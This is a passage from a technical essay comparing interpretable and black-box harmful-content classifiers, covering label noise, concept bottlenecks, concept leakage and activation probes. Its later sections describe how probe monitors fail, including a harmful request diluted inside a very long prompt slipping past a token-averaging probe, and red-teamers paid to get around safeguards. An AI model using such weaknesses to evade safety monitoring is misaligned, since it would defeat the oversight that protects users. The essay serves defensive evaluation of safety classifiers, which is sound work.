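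Label errors can even reverse the ranking. If annotators mislabeled 70 of the 100, the interpretable model would appear to lead by four points. This could happen if the annotators and the model made the same mistake, such as treating every death threat as harmful whether or not it has a real target. Berlin and Swanda found annotators making this mistake, so a keyword rule could get an inflated score on labels like theirs.

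Some evidence suggests that wrong labels are concentrated among the examples that good classifiers get wrong. In ImageNet, Guo found 1,892 images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers got wrong, and 61% of those had a wrong label. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), Astroware's report on its own safety classifier, concludes that most of the supposedly harmful prompts that the classifier missed were mislabeled. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but Zaratiana and colleagues also traced a substantial share of their classifier's apparent errors to ambiguous or arguably incorrect labels.

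Recall is especially sensitive to wrong labels when harm is rare. On the invented day with 10,000 prompts, 100 of them harmful, flipping 1% of the labels would cause 99 harmless prompts to be labeled harmful, while 99 harmful prompts would keep their label. Half of the prompts labeled harmful would then be harmless. With a 1% false positive rate, a black box with 80% recall would appear to have 40.5%, and an interpretable model with 70% recall would appear to have 35.5%. The gap between them would appear to be 5 points instead of 10. This problem is much smaller in test sets with as many harmful prompts as harmless ones.

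A developer who wants to measure the loss of accuracy should therefore have experts relabel only the prompts on which the two classifiers disagree. In the example, that means checking 100 prompts instead of 1,000.

### Word counts and word order

The packing argument requires every accurate complex model to have a simple model close to it. Semenova and colleagues illustrate that if this doesn't hold, the simple models may all be in one part of the space of models and the accurate ones in another, so even a large Rashomon set might contain no simple model.

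One of the proven results that Semenova and colleagues list bounds the error when N flat pieces approximate a smooth function of d inputs. A decision tree is made of flat pieces, because it gives the same answer to every case in a leaf. The bound shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/d), so halving it takes 2ᵈ times as many pieces. That is eight times as many for three inputs, 1,024 times for ten, and about 10¹⁵ times for fifty. A prompt represented by its word counts has thousands of inputs. The bound covers the worst case, though, and a function that depends mainly on a few inputs needs far fewer pieces. Rearrest can be predicted mostly from age and prior offenses, so the question is whether harmful text can also be identified mostly from a few inputs.

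Single words are the obvious candidates. But a rule that flags "kill" treats "kill a process", which is how programmers talk about stopping a program, the same as "kill a person". If 2% of harmless prompts use the word innocently, that one rule already exceeds a 1% limit on false positives. A model with a separate weight for each word does better, because "process" can lower the score and "person" can raise it. It still fails on these two sentences:

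- I want to kill the person that started this process.
- I want to kill the process that this person started.

The threat and the programmer's complaint contain the same ten words, so any classifier that only counts words gives them the same score and gets one of them wrong. A language model can score the threat near 1 and the complaint near 0, but a word-count model's single score will be at least half a point away from one of those. If such pairs make up a share q of the test prompts, the word-count model has an error rate of at least q/2, however much data it learns from. The accuracy lost this way depends on how common such prompts are. It could be small on ordinary traffic and large near the boundary of a policy.

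Counting phrases such as "kill the person" would fix this pair. But a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows a trillion three-word phrases, and "get rid of my neighbor for good" would need its own entry. Even a list of only the most useful phrases would be very long for a person to read.

Some harmful text contains no obviously harmful words. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets of mostly implicit toxicity, without slurs or profanity that a filter could easily catch. A third dataset, DynaHate, contains posts that people wrote to fool classifiers. In January 2024, eight popular toxicity classifiers, all neural networks, labeled between 52.9% and 58.1% of DynaHate's test posts correctly. About 44% of DynaHate is toxic, so a classifier that never flagged anything would be right about 56% of the time. If neural networks of that generation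 did this poorly, a list of bad words would hardly have done better.

*HaloGuard 1.0* treats reliance on keywords as a central problem, because words about weapons or self-harm also appear in journalism, security work and support for victims. For each harmful subcategory in its training data, Astroware wrote a harmless counterpart with the same topic and similar vocabulary but a different intention. *HaloGuard 1.0* cites a 2020 study in which Kaushik and colleagues edited texts just enough to change their correct labels, and classifiers trained on the originals failed on the edited versions.

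The smaller HaloGuard model has 0.8 billion parameters and an average F1 of 90.9 out of 100 on seven test sets. A model five times as large scores 92.0. A small network can therefore score nearly as well as a bigger one, but people can't follow how the small one reaches its decisions either, so its success doesn't show that a scorecard would come close to it.

Berlin and Swanda found that GPT-5.4 Mini applied their long definitions almost as consistently as the full GPT-5.4, but the smaller GPT-5.4 Nano disagreed with a reference model roughly ten times as often. If a small language model can't reliably follow the policy even when given the document, a list of ten rules is probably too simple to reproduce it.

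Black-box classifiers also rely on shortcuts. Zaratiana and colleagues found that many of their network's false positives came from reacting to alarming words without fully accounting for the context. A keyword rule could closely match the network's outputs on those prompts, but only by making the same mistakes.

As an earlier section explained, one way to test whether a simple model is worth searching for is to run several very different algorithms and see whether they reach similar accuracy. Mo and colleagues trained eight safety classifiers with 0.6 to 9 billion parameters on the same data. On new items from the same sources, all eight were between 87.4% and 89.2% accurate. These accuracies are similar, but the algorithms are not very different, because all eight are language models that had already learned from vast amounts of text.

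Their similarity also disappeared on unfamiliar data. Mo and colleagues tested four of the eight on two datasets that they had left out of training:

| Classifier | F1, familiar sources | F1, unfamiliar sources |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 90.5 | 66.1 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 90.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3Guard, 4B | 91.4 | 46.4 |
| Qwen3Guard, 8B | 91.3 | 36.9 |

Models that scored within one point of each other on one collection were up to 29 points apart on another. The distance in the packing argument also depends on which prompts are used to measure it. A word-count model might stay close to a language model on last month's traffic and then diverge when people start phrasing their requests differently.

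These objections apply to models whose inputs are words. A scorecard would be more likely to be accurate if its inputs captured meaning, such as whether the prompt asks for help hurting someone. A language model could supply those inputs.

### Forty versions of one toxicity classifier

There are certainly many good models for harmful text. Gomez and colleagues took the network behind the best of the eight popular classifiers, which has about 355 million parameters, and trained it 40 times on the same 4,601 labeled examples. They changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights of the final layer and the order of the training examples. They discarded five versions that were statistically significantly less accurate than the published classifier. The remaining 35 are a sample of the Rashomon set.

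They had these 35 versions label posts from four datasets and counted how often at least two versions disagreed. They repeated the experiment with a second classifier, trained on a different and larger dataset, and kept 16 of its 20 versions.

| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Versions kept | 35 | 16 |
| Posts with any disagreement | 34.2% | 23.9% |
| Average disagreement between two versions | 8.3% | 6.9% |

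This is predictive multiplicity on a large scale. Whether a platform removes a post can depend on an arbitrary random seed. Gomez and colleagues compare it to a judge who flips a coin in 34% of cases. The comparison is a little too strong, because a post counts as contested even if only one of the 35 versions disagrees with the rest. On a typical contested post, about 14% of the versions disagreed, or roughly five of the 35. The 8.3% is a better guide to what would change if a company retrained its classifier once with a new seed.

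The rate of disagreement also varied with the group a post attacked. With the first classifier, about 35% of posts attacking LGBTQ people received conflicting labels, compared with about 30% of posts attacking people for being women or men.

Disputed labels explain only part of the disagreement between versions. Gomez and colleagues used two further datasets that record each annotator's decision. The versions disagreed more on posts that had divided the annotators, but they also disagreed on posts where the annotators had been unanimous. One dataset includes posts that only one person labeled, which automatically count as unanimous. The other had at least eight annotators for each post, so its unanimous labels are better evidence of agreement.

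Disagreement on clear cases suggests that the training examples didn't fully determine how the classifier labels posts. With only 4,601 examples, many settings of its 355 million parameters fit about equally well but label new posts differently. More data might reduce the disagreement. The second classifier, trained on 100,000 examples, showed less, but it also used a different network and fewer versions, so the amount of data may not be the reason.

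The experiment shows that the Rashomon set is large and varied, but every model in the sample has the same design and number of parameters, so two of them can disagree about a post without either being simpler. Under the packing argument, this variety would be evidence for simple models only if each of the 35 networks had a readable model close to it, and word counts do not meet that condition. Training more networks of the same design would not show whether a readable model can match them, so someone would have to choose a class of readable models, search it and measure the best one against the network.

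An interpretable classifier could also have equally accurate alternatives that classify some posts differently. Gomez and colleagues cite earlier work that found conflicting predictions among simple models of income and reoffending. But with an interpretable classifier, a moderator could show a user which rule led to their post being removed, and the user could argue that the rule is bad.

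## How accurate classifiers are when they decide through readable concepts

Several research groups have built concept bottlenecks, in which a language model scores a text on named features, such as "insulting" or "could cause financial loss". A small, transparent model then makes the decision from those scores alone.

The designers hope to get most of the language model's accuracy while letting people inspect how the classifier decides. A moderator who disagrees with a verdict can find and change the feature or weight behind it. But the final model can't use anything in the text that the features leave out.

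### Adding up harms and benefits

*SAFETYANALYST* (Li, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes the most elaborate safety classifier of this kind. The classifier assumes that the AI system will give a helpful answer to the prompt. A language model lists everyone the answer might affect, the actions that could harm or benefit each of them, and the effects of each action. Each effect gets a likelihood (low is under 30%, high is over 70%), an extent from minor to major, and a label of immediate or delayed. The result is a "harm-benefit tree". In the tree for a question about phishing, one branch leads from people at risk, through fraud, to a financial loss of medium likelihood.

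Harmful actions have to fit a fixed taxonomy, which Li and colleagues group into 16 categories such as deception and self-harm. Effects come from a list of 15 kinds, from death to ecosystem damage. A formula then turns the tree into a harmfulness score H by summing over stakeholders, actions and effects:

H = Σ_stakeholders Σ_actions Σ_effects γ × W_action × W_likelihood × W_extent × W_immediacy

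Each effect contributes one product to the total, H. The factor γ reduces the contribution of benefits and later effects. Benefits have an action weight of −1, so they lower H. The classifier flags the prompt if H is above zero.

The formula has 28 adjustable weights. Sixteen are for the categories of harmful action, five set how much the likelihood and extent of harms matter, five do the same for benefits, and two discount benefits and later effects. Li and colleagues fitted the weights on 250 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, keeping each between 0 and 1.

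Here is a small tree for the failing virus experiment from the first section. Its effects and weights are invented, and the discount column combines γ with the weight for immediacy.

| Effect | Action | Likelihood | Extent | Discount | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An outbreak harms the public | 0.8 | low, 0.1 | major, 1 | later, 0.5 | 0.04 |
| A lab worker falls ill | 0.5 | medium, 0.4 | significant, 0.5 | none, 1 | 0.10 |
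| The researcher fixes the experiment | −1 | high, 1 | substantial, 0.8 | benefit, 0.2 | −0.16 |
| Patients get a vaccine | −1 | medium, 0.4 | major, 1 | benefit and later, 0.2 × 0.5 | −0.04 |

The total is −0.06, so the classifier lets the prompt through. If the language model had rated the outbreak as medium instead of low, the outbreak's contribution would have risen from 0.04 to 0.16, the total would have been +0.06, and the classifier would have flagged the prompt. Anyone can check this arithmetic, but the result depends on a label that a neural network assigned.

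Real trees are far larger. For harmful prompts, they average 15 stakeholders, 3.9 harmful actions per stakeholder and 3.6 effects per action, or roughly 210 harmful effects, plus about as many benefits. Those 400 or so entries are too many to read for every prompt, so people would look at the few that contribute most.

Li and colleagues show the contributions to the score for the prompt "Can you explain how phishing scams work?", which scored −0.05 and narrowly passed as safe. The largest harmful contribution was 0.21, for "social deficits" such as a damaged reputation among people at risk of phishing. Financial loss to the same people contributed only 0.07, because the language model had rated it less likely. Many readers would expect financial loss to contribute more, and the tree lets them see why it didn't.

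Fixing the classifier might be harder. Li and colleagues suggest that a business could raise the weight for financial loss, but none of the 28 weights depends on the kind of effect, so a death counts as much as a bad mood if the action and the three labels are the same. A business could add a weight for a kind of effect, but it would then need to refit the model or choose the weight's value by hand.

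### What the average of 0.81 includes

Li and colleagues report an average F1 of 0.81 for SafetyAnalyst and less than 0.72 for existing safety classifiers. The best of those was WildGuard, a fine-tuned language model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-4, which is not a specialized safety classifier, did slightly better than SafetyAnalyst, with 0.816 against 0.812. Here are the F1 scores, out of 100, for the two specialized classifiers:

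| Test set | Prompts | SafetyAnalyst | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 88.8 | 99.5 |
| HarmBench | 159 | 96.1 | 99.7 |
| WildGuardTest, ordinary | 960 | 90.9 | 91.7 |
| WildGuardTest, adversarial | 796 | 79.6 | 85.5 |
| AIR-Bench | 5,694 | 88.9 | 87.6 |
| SORRY-Bench | 9,450 | 75.4 | 58.2 |

WildGuard leads in four of the six rows. SafetyAnalyst has the higher average because the average counts every prompt equally, and SORRY-Bench supplies 55% of the prompts. If each row counted equally, WildGuard would average 87.0 and SafetyAnalyst 86.6.

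Only WildGuardTest includes harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything would get an F1 score of 100 on the other sets. Precision on those sets is always 1, which means F1 equals 2R/(1+R), where R is recall. The F1 scores on SORRY-Bench therefore imply that SafetyAnalyst caught about 61% of the prompts and WildGuard about 41%. That is a big difference in recall, but SORRY-Bench doesn't measure how many harmless prompts either classifier would block. WildGuard scored higher on both parts of WildGuardTest, where blocking harmless prompts lowers the score.

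Li and colleagues left out three well-known test sets, including ToxicChat, because the labels in those sets describe whether the prompt itself is harmful, while SafetyAnalyst predicts whether answering it would be harmful. The distinction is reasonable, since someone can insult a chatbot and get a polite reply that hurts nobody. But most of ToxicChat's prompts are harmless, so leaving it out also removed a useful check on false alarms.

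The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tree either. SafetyAnalyst uses two fine-tuned copies of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, while WildGuard is built on an older Mistral model. On SORRY-Bench, WildGuard failed to recognize harmful prompts in Marathi, Malayalam and Tamil, which may reflect its base model's ability in those languages more than its method of classification. SafetyAnalyst was also trained on 18.5 million features that five larger models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had generated for 18,901 prompts. A fair test, which Li and colleagues did not run, would train the same Llama model to label those prompts directly.

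Generating the tree is slow. On the same graphics processor, SafetyAnalyst took 6.12 seconds per prompt and WildGuard took 0.22. A service with 100 million prompts a day would need about 7,100 processors running nonstop instead of 255. Generating harms and benefits at the same time would halve the wait, but not the amount of computation. SafetyAnalyst is cheaper than building the trees with GPT-4o, which took 2,981 queries and cost $3.20 per tree. A company could still use SafetyAnalyst as a second stage for the few prompts that a faster classifier flags.

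A smaller tree might also be accurate enough. Li and colleagues shuffled one kind of label at a time and measured F1 on the ordinary WildGuardTest prompts. Shuffling likelihoods lowered F1 from 90.9 to 82.0. Shuffling benefits lowered it by one point, and shuffling extents or immediacy changed it by less than half a point. Li and colleagues caution that these labels may matter more on other datasets, especially where annotators disagree.

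### Adjectives instead of consequences

*Distilling Knowledge from Large Language Models* (Labadie-Tamayo, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2025) uses adjectives as concepts. Social scientists helped compile a list of adjectives that describe hateful speech and replies to it, such as "insulting", "sarcastic" and "conciliatory". For each adjective, the paper's Speech Concept Bottleneck Model prompts Llama 3.1 with the question of whether it describes the text, and uses the probability that the answer starts with "yes" as the score. This score is the same on every run, whereas a sampled answer can change. A small neural network with about 76,000 parameters then classifies the text from these scores.

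The concept model averaged a macro-F1 of 0.685 across five datasets of offensive posts, trolling, hate speech and replies to hate speech, compared with 0.713 for the best fine-tuned black box, XLM-RoBERTa-large. Macro-F1 averages the F1 of each class, so rare classes count as much as common ones.

Most of that gap comes from one dataset, CONAN, where the task is to name the strategy of a reply to hate speech, such as humor, facts or pointing out hypocrisy. The concept model scored 0.630 there, compared with 0.746 for the black box. On the other four datasets, the concept model averaged 0.699 and the black box 0.705. Adjectives seem to describe tone well but the form of an argument poorly. A developer therefore has to know roughly which features matter before choosing the concepts, which is harder for a new kind of harm.

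A network with 76,000 parameters is small but still hard to follow by hand. Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues also tried a logistic regression on the same adjective scores, which is a better test of a readable model. The regression's average was 0.670.

Logistic regression on conventional text features, such as word counts, averaged only 0.514. A transparent model can therefore capture much of what word counts miss by using a language model's answers as inputs.

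The concepts lose some information. When Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues gave the classifier opaque text embeddings from XLM-RoBERTa-base along with the adjective scores, the average rose by 1.1 points to 0.696. (The 1.8% gain in their abstract appears to be over XLM-RoBERTa-base alone.) Adding the embeddings improved results a great deal on CONAN and somewhat on one other dataset, but made them slightly worse on the remaining three.

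The real loss from using adjectives could be larger than these figures, because the concept model used a language model with 8 billion parameters to read the text, while XLM-RoBERTa-large has about 560 million. Nobody fine-tuned the larger model as a black box for comparison.

### Comparisons with the same base model

In *Concept Bottleneck Large Language Models*, Sun, Oikarinen and colleagues (2024) used the same base model, RoBERTa-base, for both the interpretable classifier and the black box. They asked ChatGPT for concepts that suit each class, such as "overpriced" for negative restaurant reviews. For the interpretable classifier, they trained the model to score between 208 and 476 concepts, depending on the dataset, and added a final layer that takes a weighted sum of the scores, with most weights near zero. For the black box, they used ordinary fine-tuning.

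The CB-LLM classifier's accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the black box's on all four datasets and slightly higher on two. But the tasks were to tell good reviews from bad ones and to sort news stories and encyclopedia entries by topic. These tasks are easier to describe with a list of concepts than a safety policy is, and the black box was right at least 94% of the time.

Sun and colleagues also built a chatbot with a neuron that detects harmful requests, and they report an accuracy of 99.96%. The concept this neuron represents is the verdict itself, so a person reading it can see that the model classified the request as harmful, but not why.

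Ranjbar, Momtazi and Homayounpoor (2026) ran a matched test on harmful text in *Gated Concept Adapters*. Their classifier learns its own concepts. Small modules read each layer of a language model and reduce it to 40 numbers, and the classifier bases its final decision only on those numbers. After training, other language models propose a name for each number based on the phrases that activate it most strongly.

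Ranjbar and colleagues trained this classifier and an unconstrained one on the same 1.4 million online comments, using the same base model and the same method for choosing thresholds. On the main toxicity label, the unconstrained classifier had an F1 of 0.716 and an AUROC of 0.973, compared with 0.708 and 0.971 for the concept version. The F1 gap was 0.8 points on that label and 1.6 points when they averaged over six labels, including threats and insults.

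The loss was much larger on a dataset of 28 emotions with 43,410 training examples, where macro-F1 fell from 0.523 to 0.459. For emotions with fewer than 100 test examples, F1 fell by an average of 12 points, compared with 3 points for the most common ones. A safety team with few examples of a new harm might see a similar loss. Ranjbar and colleagues recovered most of the loss, raising macro-F1 to 0.509, by first fine-tuning the language model without concepts, then freezing it and training only the concept modules and the final decision.

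In the emotion experiment, a control version had the same narrow layer but no pressure to keep its concepts few and distinct. It scored 0.451, about the same as the concept version, so the loss of accuracy probably came from the narrow layer, and hardly any of it from keeping the concepts few and distinct.

Zaratiana and colleagues' classifier, GLiGuard, uses the fixed rules described earlier instead of learned weights. For prompts, a category can change a "safe" verdict to "unsafe" but never the reverse, so adding categories can raise both recall and the false positive rate. Zaratiana and colleagues report an average F1 of 87.7 on prompts, against 89.4 for the best of the six larger classifiers it was compared with. GLiGuard also processes up to 16 times as many texts per second as those classifiers, so a classifier that uses readable labels can still be fast.

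The table puts these results on a common scale of 0 to 100. "Matched" means that both models used the same base model and training data.

| Source | Concepts | Measure | With concepts | Black box | Matched? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Harms and benefits | F1, harmful prompts | 81.2 | 71.7 (WildGuard), 81.6 (GPT-4) | No |
| Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues | Adjectives | Macro-F1, hate speech and replies | 68.5 | 71.3 | Same data, different base model |
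| Sun and colleagues | Phrases from ChatGPT | Accuracy, reviews and topics | 96.5 | 96.7 | Yes |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Learned, then named | F1, toxic comments | 70.8 | 71.6 | Yes |
| Ranjbar and colleagues | Learned, then named | Macro-F1, emotions | 45.9 | 52.3 | Yes |
| Zaratiana and colleagues | Categories of harm | F1, harmful prompts | 87.7 | 89.4 | No |

The toxicity test is the only matched comparison on harmful text, and it shows a loss of less than one point. It covers public comments, so the result may not hold for requests for dangerous instructions, which can be polite. All the figures are F1 or accuracy scores, so they don't show how many harmful prompts each model would catch while flagging only 1% of harmless ones.

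### Concept leakage

A concept model's scores may contain information that their names don't describe, and the final model may learn to use it. Researchers call this concept leakage. It raises accuracy, and can raise it enough to match a black box, but it makes the displayed reasons a less faithful account of how the model decided.

In a hypothetical example, a network scores prompts from 0 to 1 on the concept "names a dangerous agent". It gives 0.02 to a question about baking bread and 0.08 to a coded request for a weapon. Neither prompt names an agent, and a person would read both scores as "no". But the final model could learn to flag everything above 0.05. It would then block the coded request and give the false reason that the request names a dangerous agent.

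SafetyAnalyst could leak information through the length of its lists. It lists about 210 harmful effects on average for harmful prompts and about 89 for harmless ones. The score is a sum, so a longer list tends to raise it. Dangerous requests may well affect more people, but the language model might also list more harms because it has already classified the request as dangerous. Shuffling the categories of harmful action lowered F1 by only 2.3 points, so the number of likely harms may matter more than what they are.

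Labadie-Tamayo and colleagues had GPT-4o write a replacement for the experts' list of adjectives. The new list contained only 24% of the experts' adjectives, even allowing for synonyms, yet macro-F1 fell by just 0.3 points on one dataset and 1.9 on another. The researchers take this as a sign that the method is robust. It could also mean that any long list of scores works as a rough summary of the text, whatever the adjectives are.

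In CB-LLM, the training process may cause leakage. Sun and colleagues score each concept by how similar it is to the text, then set the score to zero if the concept belongs to a different class from the text's correct label. Suppose a reviewer complains about high prices but is positive overall. If "overpriced" belongs to the negative class, the network learns to score it as absent. The concept then means something closer to "overpriced, in a negative review". Without this correction, accuracy was 4.5 to 5 points below the black box on three of the four datasets, so CB-LLM's match with the black box depends on it.

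GLiGuard's categories may have the same problem. Zaratiana and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to label the unsafe training examples with categories of harm. If a harmless history question about a massacre never gets the label "violence", the network learns to detect violence in unsafe prompts instead of violence in general.

One way to look for leakage is to round every score to yes or no, retrain the final model and see how far accuracy falls. Leakage wouldn't account for all of any drop, since a score of 0.6 can reflect real doubt about whether a concept applies. Rounding also can't remove all leakage when there are many concepts, because 30 yes-or-no answers have over a billion possible combinations. Limiting how many concepts can affect a decision helps, and Sun and colleagues mention a measure that researchers developed for this purpose in image classifiers.

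### Checking the step from text to concepts

In all five designs, the step from text to concepts remains a black box. People can see that SafetyAnalyst gave a financial loss a medium likelihood, but not why. The concept scores can also be wrong, although they are used in the decision, whereas a highlighted word or a written reason may not have affected it.

The simplest test is to have people check the concepts against the text. Li and colleagues asked 126 online workers to do this for SafetyAnalyst. Excluding ratings that were neither plausible nor implausible, the workers rated the stakeholders it listed as plausible 76.5% of the time, but the harmful effects only 54.4% of the time. An auditor should be uneasy when a classifier reaches good verdicts from harms that people find implausible almost half the time.

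The auditor should also check whether the network's mistakes about a concept depend on whether the prompt is harmful. Suppose that, among prompts that don't name a dangerous agent, the network wrongly reports one in 2% of the harmless prompts and 30% of the harmful ones. The score is then picking up harmfulness in general. This test catches leakage that an overall error rate would hide, and it needs only a few hundred carefully labeled prompts of each type.

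Another test is to edit a text so that only one concept should change. Ranjbar and colleagues swapped the identity group mentioned in a comment and measured how much the toxicity score changed. They then learned a small adjustment to the concept weights, without retraining the language model. This cut the average change in score by almost half and lowered F1 from 0.708 to 0.698. An auditor could test similar pairs of texts for any concept, for example by adding or removing the name of an agent.

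Switching a concept off shows whether the decision depends on it. In the toxicity classifier, removing the ten numbers that contributed most lowered the predicted probability of toxicity by 0.35 on average, compared with 0.003 for ten random ones. This confirms that the classifier uses those numbers, but their names could still be wrong. Ranjbar and colleagues had language models check 100 of the names against the evidence for them, and 62 passed the stricter standard. One name that failed referred partly to anti-Muslim sentiment, but its number responded mostly to crude sexual language.

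Sun and colleagues tested whether a concept's name matched its effect. When they switched off the concept "overpriced", the classifier's verdict on 2,726 restaurant reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model classified 79% of these reviews as complaining about the price. The concept had also affected the verdict on the other 21%, which may not have mentioned high prices at all.

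None of these tests will find a missing concept. SafetyAnalyst misclassified a prompt that asked for a post persuading parents to feed honey to babies under a year old, which can make them seriously ill. The language model had not listed any physical harm to the babies, so no choice of weights could have counted it. To find such gaps, an auditor has to read the trees of harmful prompts that the classifier judged safe, with someone who knows the subject well enough to notice what is missing.

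## Simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations

Unlike a concept bottleneck, which can use only the concepts on its list, a probe predicts harm directly from the main model's activations, which number in the thousands for every token (a word or part of a word). Activations reflect word order and context, so a probe could in principle tell "kill the process" from "kill the person" in the earlier pair of sentences, which word counts cannot do. The probe's own arithmetic is as simple as a scorecard's. If probes were both accurate and interpretable, they would be strong evidence that a safety classifier can be interpretable without losing accuracy.

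### A weighted sum of unnamed numbers

Suppose a text has T tokens, and let hₜ be the list of activations that the main model computes for token t at some layer. A linear probe has a list of weights, w, with one weight for each activation, and a constant b. It takes the weighted sum for each token and averages the results:

score = b + (1/T) Σₜ w · hₜ

The probe flags the text if the score is above a threshold τ. In a made-up example with two activations, w is (2, −1) and b is −0.5. Three tokens have the activations (0.2, 0.5), (1.0, 0.3) and (0.4, 0.6), so their weighted sums are −0.1, 1.7 and 0.2. The average of these sums is 0.6, and adding b gives a score of 0.1. If τ is 0, the probe flags the text.

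Developers find the weights by fitting the probe to labeled examples, usually with logistic regression, and leave the main model unchanged. Real probes have many more weights. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) describes one with about 5,100 weights, trained on a single layer of a 32-billion-parameter model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes worked better the more layers they used.

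Nobody can dispute a weight of 0.03 on activation 2,017 the way a scorecard's reader can dispute adding a point for two prior arrests, because the activation has no label to show what it represents.

A person can still see which tokens raised the score. In the invented case, the second token contributed almost all of it, and this breakdown is exact because the score is a sum. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) looked at token scores in a similar way to study their probe's errors. The probe reacted to a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, but not when they deleted the word "emergency". But the activations for a token also depend on the tokens before it, so a high score on a word doesn't prove that the word itself caused it.

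Reading the weights also can't expose a bad cue in the training data. McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o write their examples, and words such as "minor" and "trivial" made too many of the low-stakes ones easy to identify. They found this by training a separate classifier on word counts, then removed the most obvious cases. The finished probe still sometimes misjudged serious situations because of phrases like "minor wound".

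### Nearly as good as a language model, and far cheaper

McKenzie and colleagues trained their probes on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B to detect "high-stakes" conversations, in which a bad answer could do significant harm. These include conversations with no harmful request, such as a patient asking about a drug dose. The researchers tested the probes on six datasets unlike the training examples, including medical notes and conversations about mental health.

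The best probes had an average AUROC above 0.91, about the same as language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, and needed roughly a millionth of the computation. The gap was wider at a false positive rate of 1%, where the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases and the best language model caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models should be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user.

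Adding as few as 32 training examples from the test datasets' own sources improved the probes considerably. With enough of these examples, the probes had a higher AUROC than the best prompted language model. The comparison was uneven, because McKenzie and colleagues didn't fine-tune the language models on the same examples.

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, a Google DeepMind paper, reports a similar comparison on requests for help with cyberattacks. It compares probes with Gemini models given written instructions to classify each prompt. The paper combines all error rates into one weighted figure, in which a false alarm on an ordinary prompt counts ten times as much as a missed attack.

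| Classifier | Weighted error | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Short harmful prompts missed | Very long harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.04% | 0.3% | 8.6% | 6.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.21% | 0.2% | 16.0% | 13.4% |
| Selected probe | 2.64% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 3.71% | 0.7% | 11.4% | 55.4% |
| Linear probe, averaged over tokens | 6.18% | 1.05% | 13.7% | 99.1% |

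The probe that the team selected was nearly as accurate as the two larger Gemini models, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. It is nonlinear, because it passes each token's activations through a small neural network. It then uses ten sets of learned weights to determine which tokens in a short stretch of text count most. The linear probe, whose arithmetic a person could check, had three times the error of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

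Most of that difference comes from unusual inputs. The linear probe missed fewer short harmful prompts than Gemini 2.5 Pro did, but it flagged about five times as many ordinary prompts. It failed almost completely on very long prompts.

### Long inputs

Averaging over tokens causes the failure. Suppose each harmful token has a weighted sum of 3, each harmless token has a weighted sum of −1, and b and τ are both zero. A prompt with 100 harmful tokens and 200 harmless ones scores (300 − 200)/300 = 0.33, so the probe flags it. If a user adds the same request to a large codebase, making a prompt of 900,000 tokens, the score falls to about −1, almost the same as for the code alone, and the probe misses the request. Google DeepMind trained its linear probe only on short prompts, and its long test prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

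One remedy is to compute a running score and keep its highest value. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, give each new token half the weight and everything before it the other half:

running scoreₜ = 0.5 × token scoreₜ + 0.5 × running scoreₜ₋₁

One probe takes the maximum of a running score over the text, so a short harmful passage raises the result no matter how much harmless text surrounds it. In tests on prompts about biological weapons, using one of Anthropic's Claude models, this probe performed between separate classifiers that used 2% and 9% as much compute as the main model. A probe that averaged over all tokens did worse than the smallest separate classifier tested, which used about 0.6% as much.

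Taking a maximum creates the opposite problem, since a longer text has more chances to trigger a false alarm. If each position in a harmless text had an independent one-in-a-million chance of crossing the threshold, a text with 900,000 positions would trigger a false alarm 59% of the time. In Google DeepMind's test, a linear probe with a running score missed 1.7% of the long harmful prompts but flagged 13.6% of the long harmless ones. Its overall error was 8.63%, worse than with plain averaging.

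The selected probe missed 3.0% and wrongly flagged 1.2%. Training a different nonlinear probe on long prompts also worked, but took 22 times as much compute. The simplest kind of probe lost a lot of accuracy on these inputs with both ways of combining tokens.

### Letting a probe screen and another model refuse

If the first stage of a cascade (a chain of classifiers like those in the first section) catches a share r₁ of harmful texts, and the second stage catches a share r₂ of the harmful texts it receives, the cascade catches r₁ × r₂ of all harmful texts. False positive rates multiply in the same way. In a hypothetical example, a probe catches 95% of harmful texts and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. It passes the texts it flags to a classifier that catches 90% of the harmful texts it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Together they catch 85.5% of harmful texts, with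 a false positive rate of 0.05%. The second stage removes nearly all of the probe's false positives but cannot recover the harmful texts that the probe missed.

In rough outline, Anthropic's current design uses a linear probe to monitor each response as the main model writes it. This makes training harder because the labels describe whole exchanges. A harmful exchange and a harmless one can start with the same words, and ordinary training would push the probe to give that shared opening a 50% chance of harm. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give more weight in training to positions where the probe gives a higher chance of harm. The probe can then score the opening as harmless without a penalty, but a confident false alarm incurs a large one. They also average the score over 16 tokens so that one odd token can't stop a response.

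The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people hired to get around Anthropic's safeguards, with thresholds that flagged 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. The probe did almost as well as a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a complete language model, and better than a classifier a third of that size. This is the best result here for a truly linear probe. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often, which would affect people such as vaccine researchers.

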